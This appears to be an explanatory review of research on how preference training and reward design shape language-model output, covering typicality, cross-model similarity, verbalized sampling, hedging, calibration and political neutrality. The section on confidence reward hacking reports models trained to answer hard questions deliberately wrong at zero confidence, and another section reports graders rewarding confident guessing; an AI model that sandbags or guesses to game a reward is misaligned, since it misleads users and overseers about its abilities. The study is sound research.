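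The same models then judged 200 pairs of stories from the other family. The researchers measured the probability that each model would name story A or story B as the better one, rather than having it write a verdict, and adjusted for length. No trained model's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point. With only ten prompts, this result is quite uncertain, but growth of more than about 5 points is unlikely even on the pairs that differed most.

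So a model's writing can become more typical while its judgments barely change. This doesn't refute the typicality account, because the study didn't test the raters or the reward model trained on their choices, which are what that account concerns. But it suggests that a developer can't infer from a model's writing which stories it will favor as a judge. Nik Khah and Bahreini also acknowledge that each pair compared stories from different training stages, so a preference for predictable stories is hard to separate from a preference for stories from earlier or later stages.

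Training also changed how the models responded to the word "creative". When asked which of two texts was more creative, one Zephyr version chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87 per cent of the time. Every version passed the same check when asked which text was better.

In a follow-up experiment relevant to the HelpSteer result, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce pairs of stories from one model that were equally good but differed in predictability, and could not do so reliably. They read eight pairs without knowing which story was which. Three of the less predictable stories had serious breaks in logic and scored 2 or below out of 5, while only one of the more predictable stories scored that low. The sample is tiny, but it shows how a rater could reasonably favour typical text because it is more coherent.

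### Different models, similar answers

Similar training could also make different models converge on the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and report detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered each request 50 times. They measured similarity as the average cosine between answers. One model's 50 answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from developers in different countries, scored 0.81. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

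These scores are hard to interpret without a fair comparison. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two relevant answers to the same request will be more alike than that. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, measured pairs of answers that responded to the same request with different ideas. These pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61 per cent of all same-request pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. The answers still converge, exceeding 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas, but much of the raw similarity comes from answering the same question.

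The best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two clusters of answers, one calling time a river and the other a weaver. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label answers from 43 of the original models, 90 per cent mentioned a river and only 3 per cent mentioned weaving. In answers from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent mentioned a river. One idea dominated and the alternatives were many but rare, so the answers were more concentrated than two equal clusters would be. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried. A later version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters more cautiously, as regions that stand out in a two-dimensional plot.

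Neither study has a human comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that does so eight times in ten might be repeating a human habit or exaggerating it. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but dropped them, suspecting that a language model had written most of them.

The cause of the similarity is also unsettled. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared data or training on other models' output. Typicality bias is another possible explanation. If base models learn from much the same web text, they will assign high probability to similar answers, and sharpening will make each assistant give those answers more often. The scores are also a poor measure of style, such as the use of bullets or hedges. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.111 within a model and 0.109 between models, so a shared style barely raises the score unless the topic is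 shared too.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, 25 for each item, and found that people often disagreed about which answer was better. Reward model scores followed the average human rating less closely among answers of similar quality. Some of that decline is inevitable, since small differences are harder to rank. But raters have no strong preference between such answers, so a stray difference in reward can decide which one a model produces.

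### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang, Yu and colleagues propose a remedy called verbalized sampling, which requires no training. The user asks, for example, for five jokes with a probability for each, and picks one according to those probabilities. This adds variety because the most typical reply to a request for a distribution is a varied set, rather than the particular joke that is most typical when the user asks for only one.

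They tested this on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The table gives semantic diversity as a percentage.

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Diversity rose by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, but asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced 59 to 89 per cent of the gain. Human raters scored how different pairs of texts were. They also saw little benefit from adding the probabilities when the texts were jokes, but the probabilities accounted for most of the improvement they saw in poems and stories.

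An independent test was less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the original verbalized-sampling prompt with a plain request for all possible answers to simple questions. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 78 per cent using the verbalized-sampling prompt and 93 per cent using the plain request. For a small Llama model, the figures were 89 and 92 per cent.

Asking a model once for many answers can reveal options that never appear when it is asked repeatedly for one. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), 300 separate requests for a flight destination all produced Chicago O'Hare, while a single request for a distribution produced 35 airports. The contrast is partly due to the low sampling temperature of 0.2, which strongly favours the most likely token.

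The probabilities a model writes down needn't match how often it would give each answer, but they can still be informative. As a toy test, Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet to name US states and give a probability for each. These probabilities followed the states' frequencies in a large collection of web text much more closely than repeated single answers did.

The base model of Tülu 3 70B scored 22.5 per cent for diversity. After DPO, the score fell to 5.3 per cent when the model was asked for a single answer. Verbalized sampling raised it to about 15 per cent, two-thirds of the base level, without changing the model. So the model could still give rarer answers, but the usual way of asking didn't bring them out. The score doesn't show whether these were the same answers the base model would have given.

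Model size also seems to affect the gain in diversity. The larger models in the study gained one and a half to two times as much as the smaller ones. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, for stories it would give a probability of less than 10 per cent, the stories were no less predictable than usual and tended to involve apocalypses and hidden rooms.

The method had almost no effect on refusals. Six models refused 98.2 per cent of harmful requests when asked directly and 97.5 per cent with verbalized sampling, which produced several differently worded refusals. This fits the formula, since asking for a list doesn't close a large gap in reward that training has created between two kinds of answer. Variety returns mainly among answers that raters would have liked about equally.

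### Typical, average and acceptable

An assistant's familiar, moderate answer can look like a consensus, which could mean the most common answer, the average of all answers or a statement that people on both sides accept. Suppose a town is deciding how many days a week to close its high street to cars. Of 100 residents, 45 want it closed every day, 35 want no closure and 20 want it closed at weekends. The most common answer is to close it every day, which a majority opposes. The average is about three and a half days, which nobody asked for. Supporters and opponents of closure might both accept that any closure should start as a trial, with deliveries protected and a date for review.

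The typical answer and the average can be computed from the residents' first replies, but finding a statement that both sides would accept requires asking people on each side. Ordinary preference training doesn't include this step. An answer can score well because it sounds familiar and reasonable to most raters, even if people with a stake in the dispute would reject it. Even a balanced answer may contain nothing that the two sides agree on.

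Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, to draft statements that a group can accept. The system works from the group's written opinions on a social or political issue (Tessler and colleagues, 2024, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*). *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) explains that one language model writes candidate statements and a reward model predicts how far participants will endorse them. The participants then criticise the draft, and the system revises it.

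The developers used SFT and reward modelling, the same tools that produce chat assistants, but their reward model learned to predict approval from the people whose opinions were in the input. The study's abstract reports that, in experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. The margin was modest, with just over 56 per cent preferring the machine's version. Groups were less divided after the process, but Tessler and colleagues found no such change when people only shared their opinions. The statements also included dissenting views instead of only following the majority.

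Endorsing a statement is a limited kind of agreement. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) defines common ground as what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation, without necessarily believing it deeply. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, the scholar Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's own theory, in which deliberation doesn't have to aim at agreement. Another system, Pol.is, leaves the disagreement in place. As *Habermolt* (2026) describes it, participants vote on one another's statements and the software groups them by their votes. The resulting map of opinion comes from the participants, whereas a chat assistant that lists the two sides of a dispute supplies both itself.

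## Hedging: too little on facts, too much in argument

Chat assistants have a reputation for qualifying everything, and also for giving wrong dates and invented titles without any sign of doubt. One model can deserve both complaints, because they concern different kinds of request. When a question has a factual answer, raters tend to mark down a reply that sounds unsure, and "I don't know" earns no credit when graded against an answer key. An essay on free will has no answer key. A statement that both sides of the dispute can accept usually needs some qualification, and nobody can mark "this is a deeply complex question" as wrong.

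Epistemic markers are words that signal how sure a speaker is. They include hedges, such as "maybe it's", and strengtheners, such as "I'm certain it's". A plain statement has neither. A model is well calibrated if its apparent confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it calls 70 per cent likely should be correct.

### Who hedges on the web

On question-and-answer sites, the people who answer hedge more than the people who ask. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted two expressions of certainty and two of uncertainty in posts from Stack Exchange, a network of such sites included in the Pile, a popular pretraining collection. The table gives uses per million words.

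| Expressions | In questions | In answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

The researchers also read samples of the posts and found that few of these phrases report a probability. People asking questions often write "I'm sure" when admitting ignorance, as in "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering often use "I think" to give instructions politely. Of 100 examples of "100%", only 3 expressed complete certainty, and 44 came with a negation, such as "never be 100% accurate".

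A base model that learned these patterns should be more likely to give an answer, and perhaps a good one, after a hedge. GPT-3 behaved that way when Zhou and colleagues asked it trivia questions and began its answers with one of 50 phrases. Across four sets of questions, it was right 47 per cent of the time after a hedge and 40 per cent after a strengthener. On one set, accuracy was 42 per cent after "I'm certain it's" and 56 per cent after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". GPT-4, which had been through post-training, showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 82 per cent accuracy after a hedge and 79 per cent after a strengthener.

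The web counts could plausibly explain the trivia scores, but they cover only four phrases on one network of sites, and nobody tested the link by training a model on text with the pattern reversed. The counts do show that pretraining text contains plenty of hedged answers, so a lack of examples is unlikely to be the reason if an assistant answers factual questions without hedging.

### How the assistants of 2023 lost their hedges

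In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often assistants hedged. They gave 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, to nine models publicly available in 2023, including GPT-4, Llama 2 and Claude 2. With an ordinary prompt, only 5 per cent of the answers contained any epistemic marker. The share rose to 16 per cent when the researchers asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65 per cent when they asked the model to express its certainty.

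The exam format probably lowered the first figure, because few people would hedge when the whole answer is "(B)". Across the prompts that asked for reasoning or certainty, 20 per cent of answers contained a strengthener and 14 per cent a hedge. Answers with a strengthener were right 53 per cent of the time and answers with a hedge 32 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for random choice. The wording was therefore some guide to accuracy, but answers with a strengthener were still wrong nearly half the time.

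An answer with no markers of certainty or doubt still sounds confident to readers. In a trivia game about capital cities, 25 people saw only the opening words of an AI agent's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on it nearly 90 per cent of the time when it opened with a strengthener, and just as often when it opened with a plain statement such as "The answer is". When it opened with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90 per cent of the time.

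Overconfidence also did more lasting damage than excessive doubt. In a 50-round version of the game, a group that saw five confidently wrong answers early on decided correctly 86 per cent of the time in the rounds where the markers were accurate. A group that had seen five needlessly hesitant answers decided correctly 98 per cent of the time in its later rounds.

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the training stage responsible. In the GPT-3 family, the base model and the SFT model used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model used more strengtheners than hedges. The Llama 2 base and chat models differed in the same way, but the chat models had been through both SFT and RLHF, so that comparison can't show which stage caused the difference.

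Next they tested a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project on questions about capitals, with replies that used 30 common phrases. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between a plain statement and a hedge gives a predicted probability of more than 99 per cent that a rater would choose the plain one.

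The raters' own preferences were much weaker. In four preference datasets used to train that reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47 per cent of the preferred texts and 5.02 per cent of the rejected ones. Raters chose text with a hedge 9 per cent less often than plain text. They showed no preference for strengtheners, which were also slightly more common in rejected texts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the raters were biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty.

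A mild preference against hedging in the data apparently became a near-certainty in the reward model, much as happened with lists when the two answers were otherwise identical. But the replies in the reward-model test were only openings such as "I think it's", so the model may have been scoring text unlike anything it had trained on. The preference datasets also don't control for correctness. Writers and models both hedge more when they know less, so raters may have rejected some hedged answers for being wrong rather than for hedging.

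### The same answer with a higher number

A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the confidence attached to it. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) took nearly 3,000 pairs of answers from the RewardBench test and made two versions of each answer, one ending with a random confidence score from 7 to 10 and the other with a score from 0 to 3. A prompt explained that the scores were out of ten. The table shows how often each model preferred the high-confidence version, calculated from the paper's counts.

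| Model used as judge | When the answer was the better of its pair | When it was the worse |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 97.0% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3-8b-rm-mixture | 97.5% | 94.0% |
| Tülu 2 7B after DPO | 59.6% | 59.0% |

A good judge would prefer high confidence in the first column and low confidence in the second. ArmoRM and the Llama reward model preferred high confidence in both. When Leng and colleagues gave the better answer a low confidence score and the worse answer a high one, ArmoRM preferred the worse answer in 59 per cent of pairs, up from 8 per cent without the scores. The Tülu model, an assistant that can also act as a judge because it was trained with DPO, had a much weaker bias.

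Ordinary preference data rarely contains anything like the appended line. A reward model might treat "Confidence: 2" as a low grade for the answer, in which case the test is weaker evidence of how it scores words like "perhaps". But the test's result fits the results for capitals, and the test avoids the problem that hedged answers are more often wrong.

Two assistants trained on preferences also gave higher confidence scores than their SFT versions, mostly near the top of the scale. The paper reports that ordinary PPO training worsened calibration, but its own results are mixed. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. This error fell in 9 of 12 tests for Llama 3 8B and rose in 8 of 12 for Mistral 7B.

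This is probably because the assistants were already close to maximum confidence. If a model is overconfident in every confidence band, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so adding the error to the accuracy gives its average confidence. On school maths problems with step-by-step reasoning, the SFT version of Llama was right 54.8 per cent of the time with an error of 43.7 points, which implies an average confidence of 98.5 per cent. After PPO, it was right 73.9 per cent of the time with an error of 25.7 points, which implies 99.6 per cent. PPO made the model slightly more confident and much more accurate, so its calibration error fell even though it expressed almost no doubt.

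One of the remedies that Leng and colleagues propose removes the confidence line before scoring. The reward model gives the bare answer a score $\hat r$, and the training program adjusts it:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

Here $\bar r$ is a running average of recent scores and $s$ is the stated confidence, from zero to one. Stating 90 per cent confidence adds 0.8 points if the answer scored one point above average and subtracts 0.8 if it scored one point below. On a test of everyday reasoning, where Llama answered directly, the method cut the calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046 with almost no change in accuracy. It needs no answer key, but it relies on the reward model's score as a substitute for correctness, so a persuasive wrong answer would still earn a reward for confidence.

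### Why an answer key favours guessing

Where an answer key exists, grading against it can discourage expressions of doubt even without raters. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The paper compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who is 30 per cent sure of an answer earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by leaving a blank.

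That holds for any probability of being right above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found only one, WildBench, that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. RLVR usually grades answers the same way, so it rewards guessing during training.

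Pretraining alone can lead a model to invent facts. A model can't infer a person's birthday from their name, so it can only memorise it. Kalai and colleagues argue that if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Post-training could teach the model to express uncertainty, but right-or-wrong grading doesn't reward that.

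The argument applies to abstaining, but not directly to hedging. A grader that checks only the date gives "It's probably 30 September" the same mark as "30 September". So this kind of reward penalises "I don't know" but gives a model no reason to drop "probably" or to use it accurately.

Some exams have long discouraged guessing by deducting marks for wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues propose a version in which the grader states a threshold $t$, gives one point for a correct answer and none for abstaining, and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A guess with probability $p$ of being right then earns $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$ on average, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. With a threshold of one half, a wrong answer loses a full point, so the 30 per cent guess earns an average of $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ points.

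### Rewarding an accurate estimate of confidence

Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) lets the model guess but makes it state how likely the guess is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is one for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, and $q$ is the confidence the model states. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade probabilities. If the answer has probability $p$ of being correct, the average reward is

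$$p\,[1-(1-q)^2] - (1-p)\,q^2 = p^2 - (p-q)^2$$

The last term is zero when the model states its true probability and lowers its score otherwise. When that term is zero, only $p^2$ remains, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The table applies this to the 30 per cent guess.

| Response | Average right-or-wrong reward | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", at 0% confidence | 0 | 0 |
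| The guess, at 30% confidence | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| The guess, at 100% confidence | 0.3 | −0.4 |

RLCR still rewards an honest guess more than "I don't know", so it trains a model to attach a probability to its best attempt rather than decline to answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model would sometimes have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

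| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: calibration error | Other tests: accuracy | Other tests: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

For the RLVR model, accuracy and calibration error add up to one in both sets of tests, which means it stated nearly 100 per cent confidence whatever the question. Its calibration error fell on HotpotQA because training improved its accuracy there, and rose on the other tests because its accuracy hardly changed. RLCR lost less than a percentage point of accuracy on HotpotQA and almost eliminated the calibration error.

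The change in reward mattered more than asking the model to reflect. When Damani and colleagues told the RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty before giving a confidence number, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model had an error of 0.09 even without that analysis. On unfamiliar tests, though, the RLCR model's error was still large, at 0.21, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that contradicted one another. The experiment measured only the confidence number, which the model gave in a separate field, and didn't test whether the model's sentences became more tentative when that number was low.

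### When a model games the confidence reward

Small changes to the formula can reward a model for being wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. The simplest such change drops the first $c$ from the RLCR formula, leaving only the penalty. The highest possible reward is then zero, which a model can always get by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence.

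A less obvious case keeps the correctness reward but doubles the penalty. An honest answer then earns $p - 2p(1-p)$ on average, which simplifies to $p(2p-1)$ and is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. The 30 per cent guess averages −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence scores zero. The best policy is therefore to try the easy questions and deliberately answer the hard ones wrong, with zero confidence.

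Tan and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B with each of these rewards. The table shows accuracy on HotpotQA questions with some of the source paragraphs removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| RLCR with double penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Penalty only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, accuracy fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected from the formula. Some models trained with rewards of this kind replied "Unknown" with zero confidence. RLCR's own reward avoided this problem, and Tan and colleagues prove that it gives a model no incentive to fail on purpose.

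Replying "Unknown" to a question the model would probably get wrong isn't obviously bad, since a grader who deducts a full point for errors encourages it. But on a set of harder maths problems, the double penalty drove accuracy to almost zero even on the easy questions, which the same model could get right more than half the time under the ordinary reward. On another maths set, accuracy barely changed. The formula shows how much the model can gain by replying "Unknown", but evidently not whether it will learn to do so in training. The models were also small, with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters.

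### Hesitation in essays

All these rewards depend on someone being able to check the answer. Nobody can do that for argumentative prose, where a different kind of hedging appears. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) compared 75 essays by experts, 75 by non-experts and 75 by four models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The human essays came from magazines and websites and predate ChatGPT. The models wrote about the same topics.

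The study divides epistemic markers into "genuine" and "performed". A genuine marker indicates how strong a claim is or what it is based on, as in "The replication failure probably reflects sampling variance" or "Judging by the biopsy results". A performed marker sounds uncertain but does neither. One kind calls the subject complex, as in "deeply nuanced and admits no easy answers". The other refers to another point of view without describing it, as in "From a certain perspective, free will and determinism are compatible."

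| Essays by | Performed markers per sentence | Genuine markers per sentence | Complexity phrases per essay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.057 | 0.283 | 4.6 |
| Non-experts | 0.058 | 0.182 | 4.8 |
| Models | 0.114 | 0.242 | 7.3 |

A 100-sentence essay would contain about 11 performed markers if a model wrote it and 6 if a person did. The models also left the question open at the end of 24 per cent of their essays, compared with 8 per cent for non-experts and under 3 per cent for experts. They used genuine markers at a rate between those of the two human groups, so they didn't overuse every kind of qualification.

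The study classifies markers by their wording, not by what the writer believed, so a "performed" marker isn't necessarily insincere. An ordinary "may" counts as genuine even if a model adds it to every sentence from habit, and so do "certainly" and "clearly", which aren't hedges. "It depends on how one defines causation" counts as performed, though in a philosophy essay it could be the most precise thing to say, particularly if the next sentence gives two definitions. The annotator judged these markers sentence by sentence.

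Other researchers count almost the opposite set of words. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "might", "may", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear" as hedges, unless a word like "not" comes just before them. Bakhshi's scheme would class nearly everything on its hedge list as genuine, but the list would miss a phrase like "admits no easy answers". Two studies could therefore both be right while reaching opposite conclusions about whether models hedge too much.

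Bakhshi's summary ratio, which divides the density of genuine markers by the density of performed markers plus one, also obscures part of the pattern. It ranks the models between experts and non-experts, but the added one is so much larger than any of the densities that the performed markers hardly affect the result. Dividing the averages directly puts the models last, with about two genuine markers for each performed one, compared with about three among non-experts and five among experts.

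The instructions may matter most. Every model was told to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and "engage honestly with uncertainty". Bakhshi thinks this reduced performed hesitancy, so that ordinary output would contain more of it. It could just as easily have increased it, since a model told to discuss uncertainty may write more about it. Either way, the human writers had no such prompt, and the result doesn't measure what models do by default. A language model also annotated the essays, without a formal check against human coders. The four models didn't differ significantly, but with only 12 to 31 essays each, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

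Even so, the examples show how an essay can sound humble and still be overconfident. Calling consciousness "deeply nuanced" doesn't weaken any specific claim about it, and the next sentence can still state a doubtful fact flatly. Such a remark also gives raters no reason to penalise it for leaving a question unanswered. InstructGPT's developers suspected that their request for humility had taught the model to hedge, and a reward model that favours vague wording more than people do would also encourage hedging. Bakhshi's study doesn't test any of these causes, and the caveats that assistants add to political essays may have other causes.

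### Whether the words track confidence

A model's hedges could still be useful if it used them consistently, even with meanings of its own. If "perhaps" always accompanied answers that the model was 80 per cent sure of, readers could learn what it meant. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 assistants, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 datasets.

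The researchers estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by asking the same question several more times and calculating the share of new answers that did not contradict it. A marker's confidence is the average over all the sentences that contain it. If a model writes "likely" in 40 sentences and, on average, 85 per cent of the new answers do not contradict them, "likely" has a confidence of 0.85 for that model and dataset. They also treated the absence of a hedge as a marker.

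The table shows some of the results. The first column gives the typical gap between a marker's average confidence and the model's confidence in new sentences containing that marker, within the same dataset. The second gives the same gap for sentences from a different dataset. The spread is how much average confidence varies between markers within a dataset, as a fraction of their overall average.

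| Model | Gap, same dataset | Gap, different dataset | Spread between markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Within one dataset, a marker's meaning was fairly stable, but for GPT-5 the gap more than doubled when the dataset changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks the most reliable, but its markers also differed least from one another. When nearly every phrase goes with the same level of confidence, a phrase's average predicts new sentences well, but the reader learns very little from the phrase. Across the 13 models, larger ones generally used markers more consistently but did not distinguish more clearly between them.

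The order of the markers was more stable than their values. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rankings on different datasets had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Much of that consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.39, and for Qwen3 32B it fell from 0.88 to 0.27. But for Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model in that comparison, it stayed at about 0.78. So for most of these models, the presence of a hedge is informative, but the choice of hedge, such as "perhaps" or "likely", is much less so.

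For many of the models, the confidence a marker reflected also varied with the difficulty of the test. "Likely" accompanied more consistent answers on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a reader who learned what the word meant on easy questions would trust it too much on hard ones. When four of the models were told that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, their markers became even harder to tell apart.

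Consistency is an imperfect measure of confidence, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The prompt also told the models to be brief and to use at most one marker per sentence when uncertain, so these answers, like Bakhshi's essays, show how fairly recent models hedge when someone brings up uncertainty. They don't update the 5 per cent figure from 2023, which came from models that were given no such request.

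## Llama 3.1 on political prompts before and after post-training

Readers are most likely to notice an assistant's even-handedness on political questions. Llama 2's chat version set out both sides much more often than its base model. In *The Neutral Mask*, Vanderbilt University political scientist Tam (2026) looked for this kind of change inside a later model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tam gave the base model and Meta's assistant version the same 84 sentence openings on contested policies, history, science and everyday matters. The table shows how each model continued five of them. "Medicare for All" is a proposal for universal public health insurance in the United States, and DEI stands for diversity, equity and inclusion.

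| Opening | Base model | Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion access in America should be | "a right, not a privilege", followed by a statistic on counties without a provider | Calls it "a complex and sensitive topic" and starts listing arguments |
| Medicare for All would | "be a disaster for the American people", followed by an attack on the Democrats | Describes a proposed reform that would cover all citizens |
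| Donald Trump's presidency was | "a disaster for the environment" | Gives the dates of his term, then some "key aspects" |
| DEI programs in the federal government are | Endorses them as worthwhile and legally required | Describes what the programmes are designed to promote |
| The best way to cook a steak is | To sear it, then finish it in the oven | "a matter of personal preference", followed by a numbered list of methods |

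The base model did not consistently take one political side. It attacked a Democratic health proposal and then a Republican president's environmental record, and it might have taken the opposite side on either if given the same opening again. Sometimes it continued in the voice the opening suggested. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" as that conservative think tank might describe itself, and "The ACLU fights for" in the first person plural, as if the civil liberties group had written it. The assistant described both organisations from the outside and listed their positions.

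Tam describes the assistant's text as neutral and multi-perspective on all 84 openings. This is one researcher's reading, made without independent raters or a count of the arguments on each side. Of the four political answers in the table, only the one on abortion clearly sets out to give opposing arguments. The others mostly describe their subject, and a critic of DEI programmes might not consider a description of the programmes' official aims neutral. So the assistant avoided taking sides, but it didn't always present opposing arguments.

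Tam included the steak opening as a control and judged the two models' advice to be similar. It is, but the base model recommends one method, while the assistant gives a numbered list of options without choosing one. The same assistant answered a question about home energy in much the same way in *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), an earlier paper by Tam. It began "The answer depends on several factors" and listed the choices, even while Tam was altering its activations to make it more partisan. Two examples can't show how common this is, but they suggest that some of the political balance comes from a general habit of surveying the options. Developers can also train for political balance on purpose, which would add to that habit.

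### A partisan score for each opening

To measure partisanship inside the model, Tam used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The probe's training data were 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress, labelled by party. For each tweet, the assistant's activations at a layer just past the middle of the network form a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. The probe finds the direction $\hat{\omega}$ that best separates the two parties' tweets, and the partisan score of a text is its position along that direction:

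$$s = h \cdot \hat{\omega}$$

Positive scores are on the Republican side. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets −0.086. Given one random tweet from each party, the probe would score the Republican one higher about 93.5 per cent of the time, so the assistant's activations carry information about party.

Tam then computed the score of each of the 84 openings in both models.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | Range | Mean | Standard deviation |
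|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.500 | 1.253 | 1.753 | 0.101 | 0.235 |
| Assistant | −0.011 | 0.388 | 0.399 | 0.169 | 0.07 |

After post-training, the range was less than a quarter of its earlier size and the standard deviation less than a third. Tam concludes that post-training compressed the partisan signal. The base model's range depends heavily on the Heritage Foundation opening, whose value of 1.253 is almost five standard deviations above the mean. That outlier doesn't account for all of the compression, because without it the base model's standard deviation would still be about 0.20, nearly three times the assistant's.

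It is less clear that partisanship is what shrank. Tam trained the probe only on the assistant's activations and warns that the base model's scores should not be read as partisan. A score of 1.253 supports this warning because it is about 12 standard deviations above the average for Republican tweets, far outside the values on which the probe learned to distinguish the parties. A second probe trained on the base model's activations would show whether that model represents party in the same direction, but Tam did not train one.

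The prompt format could also have narrowed the spread of the assistant's scores. Tam does not say whether the assistant received the openings as chat messages or as bare text, though replies such as "I'll provide a neutral summary" suggest chat. In chat format, the same formatting marker follows every user message. The earlier paper used activations at the last token of each text. If Tam did the same, the assistant's 84 scores may all come from that one marker, while the base model's come from different words, such as "be", "would" and "was". Scores taken at the same token would probably be closer together regardless of how post-training had affected the model's politics. Giving both models the same bare text would show whether the format narrowed the spread.

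### Five political features and one for layout

A single score can't show what a model is representing, so Tam broke the activations down further with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

Each $d_i$ is the direction of one feature, $z_i$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $b$ is a constant. The dictionary had 32,768 features, and at most 64 could be active at once.

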